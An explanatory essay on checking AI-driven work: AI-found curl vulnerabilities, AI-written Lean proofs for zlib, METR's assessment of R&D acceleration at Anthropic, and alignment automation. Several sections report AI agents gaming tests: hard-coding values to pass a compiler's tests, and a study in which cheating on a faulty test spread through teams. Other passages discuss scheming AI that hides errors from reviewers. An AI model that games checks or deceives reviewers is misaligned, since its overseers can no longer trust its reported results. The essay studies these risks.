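AI has helped find many vulnerabilities that earlier checks missed. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 such vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other person or group has found. Curl had already been tested for years by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

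The flaws existed before anyone reported them, so finding them lets the maintainers make curl safer. But attackers can use the same tools, and a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix.

curl's version of October 14 fixed 24 vulnerabilities. The team also had to add 55 patches to three older versions that some customers still use, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 16, 2026. On December 5, another 19 vulnerabilities were awaiting publication with the next release. That week Anthropic's scanner sent 25 more findings, and the team put them all off until after the release, Stenberg's weekly email of December 5, 2026 says.

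Writing the fix is seldom the slowest step at curl. In the slides on high-volume reports, Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. Assessing a report takes hours or days, and afterwards someone has to work out which versions have the flaw and write a public warning. Fixes can still pile up when many reports arrive together. Of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's November batch, 11 remained unfixed 13 days later.

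Other organisations are under similar pressure. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that AI has been finding software flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. By their account, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025, though this count doesn't show how many remain unfixed. Microsoft fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities in its July update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches.

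Hurried repairs can cause new failures. In November, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies had outages within about a week. Hendrix and Faler take this as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking systems. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause of each outage.

AI can also write patches, but people still have to check them. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of a study in which about half of AI-written patches for vulnerabilities failed. At curl, some of the patches that came with Anthropic's findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the problem and write the fix.

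The flood of reports might ease once AI has found most of the old flaws. In May, a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but the curl team confirmed only one, which was minor. Stenberg thought that flaws were getting harder to find because earlier AI tools had found the easier ones. But Anthropic later reported a much more serious flaw, only the third since 2021 that curl has rated "high", and the team brought its October release forward to fix it (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Programmers also add new flaws as they change the code.

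So far the reports have taken a lot of time from curl's development without stopping it. In his weekly email of November 14, 2026, Stenberg called it a challenge to make room for improvements. The developers still find time for some, and the weekly email of December 5 mentions 15% faster processing of web addresses. The extra work falls on a few people. Stenberg described working longer hours than ever and worrying about the health of the other maintainers.

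### The falling cost of proving code correct

A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs in advance, so nobody has to find them one at a time. The obstacle used to be labour. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took 20 person-years, about ten times as long as designing and writing it, according to ImperialViolet.

In early 2026, a general-purpose AI did comparable work on a smaller program with little human help. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude translate zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean. The Lean version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that decompressing the compressed data always returns the original.

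Senjak (2018) had already proved a similar theorem for Deflate, the compression method at the core of zlib, using the proof assistant Coq. That proof was a doctoral project, whereas de Moura reports that Claude had no special training in proving theorems.

ImperialViolet reports that several current AI models could each prove the facts about Zstandard tables in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the allowance on a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change some of the code to make it easier to reason about.

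Comparing 20 minutes with 20 person-years would exaggerate the saving, because seL4 is an entire kernel and the Zstandard proof covers one function. De Moura also acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system and has an unusually clear specification. But the AI proofs show that proving small, well-specified programs correct no longer takes months of expert labour.

### What the zlib theorem leaves unproved

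The original theorem covers every compression level and all data smaller than one gigabyte. The size limit came from how Claude built the proof, not from the compression method. In June, the Lean FRO (2026) presented a later version that replaced the fixed limit.

The theorem doesn't show that the program makes files smaller, and it would still be true if "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged. It also doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files. The library's tests provide evidence of that, but only for the cases they include.

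The theorem also applies only to data that the program itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover damaged files or files that an attacker has designed to cause trouble. And it applies to the Lean translation, so any flaws in the C version that most computers use are still there.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for what the proofs had missed. Claude ran the Lean version more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found two serious bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered.

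The first bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about that code. A 156-byte file could give its unpacked size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would try to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, then crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs. To store a block of data, the runtime added 24 bytes to the size requested. If the request was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes for a far larger amount of data, which could overwrite other parts of memory. The bug was in every version of Lean at the time, so it may have affected other Lean programs too.

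The search found no memory errors in the verified compression code itself, which is impressive because such errors have often affected compression software written in C. The proofs seem to have worked for the code they covered.

Proving all of curl correct would be much harder, perhaps mainly because its maintainers would first have to specify what it should do. Its many options can interact in ways that the documentation doesn't clearly describe, and the maintainers would have to decide what counts as correct for each of those combinations. Three of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos claimed to have found were shortcomings that the documentation already mentioned. The length of the proof may be less of an obstacle. curl has about 176,000 lines of code, so at seL4's ratio of about 23 lines of proof per line of code, it would need some four million lines of proof, less than a third as many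 as Anthropic's agents wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

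## AI research on AI, with and without a score to check against

AI companies also use AI to develop their next models. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could keep accelerating unless something, such as checking, slows it down. Forecasts of when AI will overtake people therefore depend partly on how well researchers can check AI's research.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

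METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

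METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), which is the part that bears most directly on checking. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

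The public figures suggest that checking slows automated research but doesn't cap it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers wrote eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, The Decoder reports. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, which 130 employees surveyed in March put at fourfold (the median estimate). Progress on the index only doubled. Checking is only one possible reason for the gap, since better models also require computing power and good ideas.

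The amount of code suggests that other work isn't a strict bottleneck, an argument Thomas Kwa of METR has examined. By Amdahl's law, if developers used to spend half their time on tasks that all code requires, such as planning and review, faster coding alone could at most double their output. An eightfold increase means that those tasks also got faster, or that developers now write a lot of code with less planning and review.

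The term "well-specified" also excludes deciding which question to study and working out whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug, because a well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can score. Even code that passes its tests may be unfit to use, as METR found when maintainers judged it. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

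### Cheap scores and how they fail

Much AI research is easier to check than work in most other sciences. A researcher who changes a training method can measure the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A change meant to improve reasoning can be tested on a benchmark, and one meant to save time can be timed. An agent can run such checks thousands of times without human help.

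AI does especially well where these checks are easy to run. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* describes tests in which AI completed what looked like 3–12 months of useful work on software projects that were easy to check. It made between a few days' and a week's worth of expert progress on a research target that experts had already optimized heavily. It had poor ideas, chose experiments badly and wasted time waiting for runs to finish.

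When a score is easy to compute, an agent can try many changes, and some will appear to improve the score by luck. Suppose 100 changes have no real effect, and chance typically moves each benchmark result by half a point. The best of the 100 will appear to gain about 1.25 points. Testing that change on new questions would expose the mistake, but an agent that keeps testing on those questions will eventually overfit to them too.

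Gains can also shrink or vanish at larger scale. Suppose a change lowers a small model's loss by 2%, and the advantage halves each time the computing used for training rises tenfold. With 1,000 times as much computing, the gain is only 0.25%. A researcher could find this out only by running a test at that larger scale, with 1,000 times the computing of the original test. Conversely, tests on small models could miss real improvements. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that much progress depends on algorithms that emerge only at new scales.

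Good scores can also become uninformative. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already get nearly everything right, and METR gives this as one of its reasons for caution about its estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

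The remaining problem is reward hacking, as when Anthropic's agents hard-coded values into their compiler just to pass its tests. Someone who reads the code may catch this, but in a team of agents the trick can spread before anyone does.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and report a task they could not complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

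When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The difference came from telling team agents, in one sentence, that passing code would be accepted. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who had an empty record and didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

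Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agreement between agents who have seen an accepted cheat is therefore nearly worthless as evidence. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, all three cheat about once in 2,900 tries. If the first still cheats 7% of the time, but the other two see its accepted cheat and each copy it 94% of the time, all three cheat about once in 16 tries.

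Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer's recall, the usual measure of its performance, was excellent at above 99%. But even a rejected cheat shows the reader how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. The models of scientific literature by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues assume that nobody builds on a claim once someone has marked it false, but these agents often did.

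Warnings worked better early, before the record had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent explained in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% when the record had accepted the cheat. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one agent planted in each network always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one of the two problems, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. On the other, none of the 3,055 agents tested alongside the planted ones cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

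This also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These rates would probably be lower in ordinary research, where honest work can usually pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But agents that improve a training method together need a shared record of what worked, and in these experiments the cheating spread through such a record. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. That would help with a program, but a laboratory can write hidden tests only for things it knows how to test.

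### Research without a reliable score

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Some of it can be scored, for example by how often a model refuses harmful requests. But nobody can yet test whether a method will control a system far more capable than the people who built it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether AI could do this work anyway. He sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some work by whether a number, such as a benchmark score, goes up. In ordinary empirical science, experts run experiments and mostly agree on what good work looks like. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, rests on arguments that experts often dispute. Alignment involves a lot of conceptual research, and Carlsmith thinks this part will be the hardest to evaluate.

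Carlsmith would automate the empirical part first and use the results to get better at judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant errors in a set of arguments and see which supervision methods help people find them. They can also examine both an AI's conclusion and how the AI reached it.

Checking AI research gets harder if the AI is scheming, meaning it deliberately hides its own aims. Such an AI could hold back its best ideas or put errors where reviewers rarely look. The share of honest mistakes a reviewer catches would then be a poor guide to the share of deliberate ones it catches.

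In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that early powerful AI is more likely to produce "slop", or bad work, than to plot against its developers, and he expects the slop to be the greater danger. A company might ask an AI how to align superintelligence, get a plausible but flawed answer, see nothing wrong with it and go ahead.

In most AI research, people discover slop fairly soon, because a worthless training trick doesn't make the next model any better. But a worthless alignment method may not visibly fail until a model is capable enough for the failure to be a disaster. Wentworth is therefore worried about the one area that has neither a score to check against nor a later check through use.

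The usual reply is to set a more modest goal. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that AI only has to become good enough to do alignment research better than people can. Leike also expected people to find evaluating such research easier than producing it. Under this plan, nobody has to judge a complete solution for superintelligence, because each generation of AI helps align a slightly more capable one.

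That makes each check easier, but more checks have to work. If there are ten generations and each has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that nobody notices, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten avoid one. The reply also depends on evaluation being easier, which Wentworth disputes for this kind of work. That disagreement is still open, and a trial on an easily scored problem can't settle it.

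### What happened when Claude did alignment research

In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, Anthropic had copies of Claude propose hypotheses, run experiments and analyse the results. The copies studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are.

The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 70% after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

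Claude's agents scored 0.97 on small, freely available models, according to *claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that on new tasks the score was 0.94 for mathematics, which had one clear measure, but only 0.47 for reviewing code. It also reports that when Anthropic tried the best method on the system it used to train Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. One suspected reason is that the agents had fitted their method to quirks of the small models.

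The trial shows that AI can search quickly for methods when a problem has a score, though Anthropic acknowledged that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation. A score isn't enough, however, because the method that scored 0.97 performed much differently elsewhere than its score suggested. Anthropic discovered this by running the method on a production model and measuring the result. Nobody can run a second test like that in advance for a method meant to control superintelligence.

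Attempts to automate messier safety research had problems sooner. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE* describes agents that skipped careful work and made bad judgement calls, although persistence sometimes made up for this. It predicts that these faults will soon be fixable, at least for well-specified safety research.

### How forecasts count experiments

In forecasts of AI research, checking appears mainly as experiments, which take computing and time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must have become for overall progress to double. More training computing also improves models, and it has not sped up. Better algorithms must therefore be arriving two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that

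speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment computing)

Without more computing power for experiments, labour has to increase four- to ninefold to make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because the easiest improvements have already been made. Extra labour therefore always speeds up progress somewhat, but most of it is lost because progress also requires experiments.

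Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. Doubling algorithmic progress then takes 3.5 times the labour if computing stays the same, but only twice as much if computing doubles too. On this account, AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, and more capacity to run experiments explains much of the rest.

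Neither formula has a ceiling, and that assumption matters more than the weights. Suppose instead that experiments become a real bottleneck, and that with computing for experiments fixed,

speed of algorithmic progress = 1 / (½ + ½ × labour^(−½))²

Under this formula, the speed can never exceed four times the old rate. With six times the labour, it gives a speed-up of 2.0 and Cotra's formula gives 2.4, a difference too small to detect with METR's data. With 100 times the labour, they give 3.3 and 10. An acceleration that looks unlimited today could therefore be more than halfway to its limit.

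Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, makes a similar point without the formula. Progress doubled without computing limiting it, which rules out the strictest views on bottlenecks. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, which Davidson has always found the most plausible version. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast if AI fully automates AI research, even if that speedup doesn't lead to further speedups.

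*Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined the same feedback. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that doubling the total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. The paper's estimates for different kinds of software fell on both sides of that threshold, and accounting for the computing needed for experiments would make acceleration less likely.

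The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the fastest progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Before METR's report, the one who expected the fastest progress gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast has since moved a long way, based on an estimate whose best evidence is secret.

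The project's model does account for experiments, including the computing they need and the skill of choosing them. It accounts for code checking less directly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to forecast when coding will be automated from how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they extrapolate the amount by which this speedup exceeds 1. For example, if engineers are now 1.5 times as fast, repeatedly doubling the excess of 0.5 makes them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. Time spent reviewing AI's code already lowers the first figure, but the later ones will be too high if review takes up a growing share of the work.

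All these calculations account for how long experiments take better than for how often their results are misleading. If a constant third of reported improvements disappear at full scale, progress is about a third slower and the forecasts move by months. But if agents get better at gaming scores faster than laboratories improve the scores, that share will grow, and extrapolating from today's pace would be a mistake.

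### Adding time to check

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to get through this stage safely. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. A wait gives people time to find a model's faults before they use it to build its successor.

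Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much these waits would delay automation. If a company kept to the 14 days throughout, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

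In Lifland's model, Anthropic's decision to put off training its next AI model by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. As in Amdahl's law, the overall effect depends on whether the rest of the work has to wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation hopelessly inadequate. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability, as Häggström supposes, the waits add up to 84 days. That may be enough time to run many existing kinds of tests, but it is much less likely to be enough to invent a test that alignment research now lacks. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.
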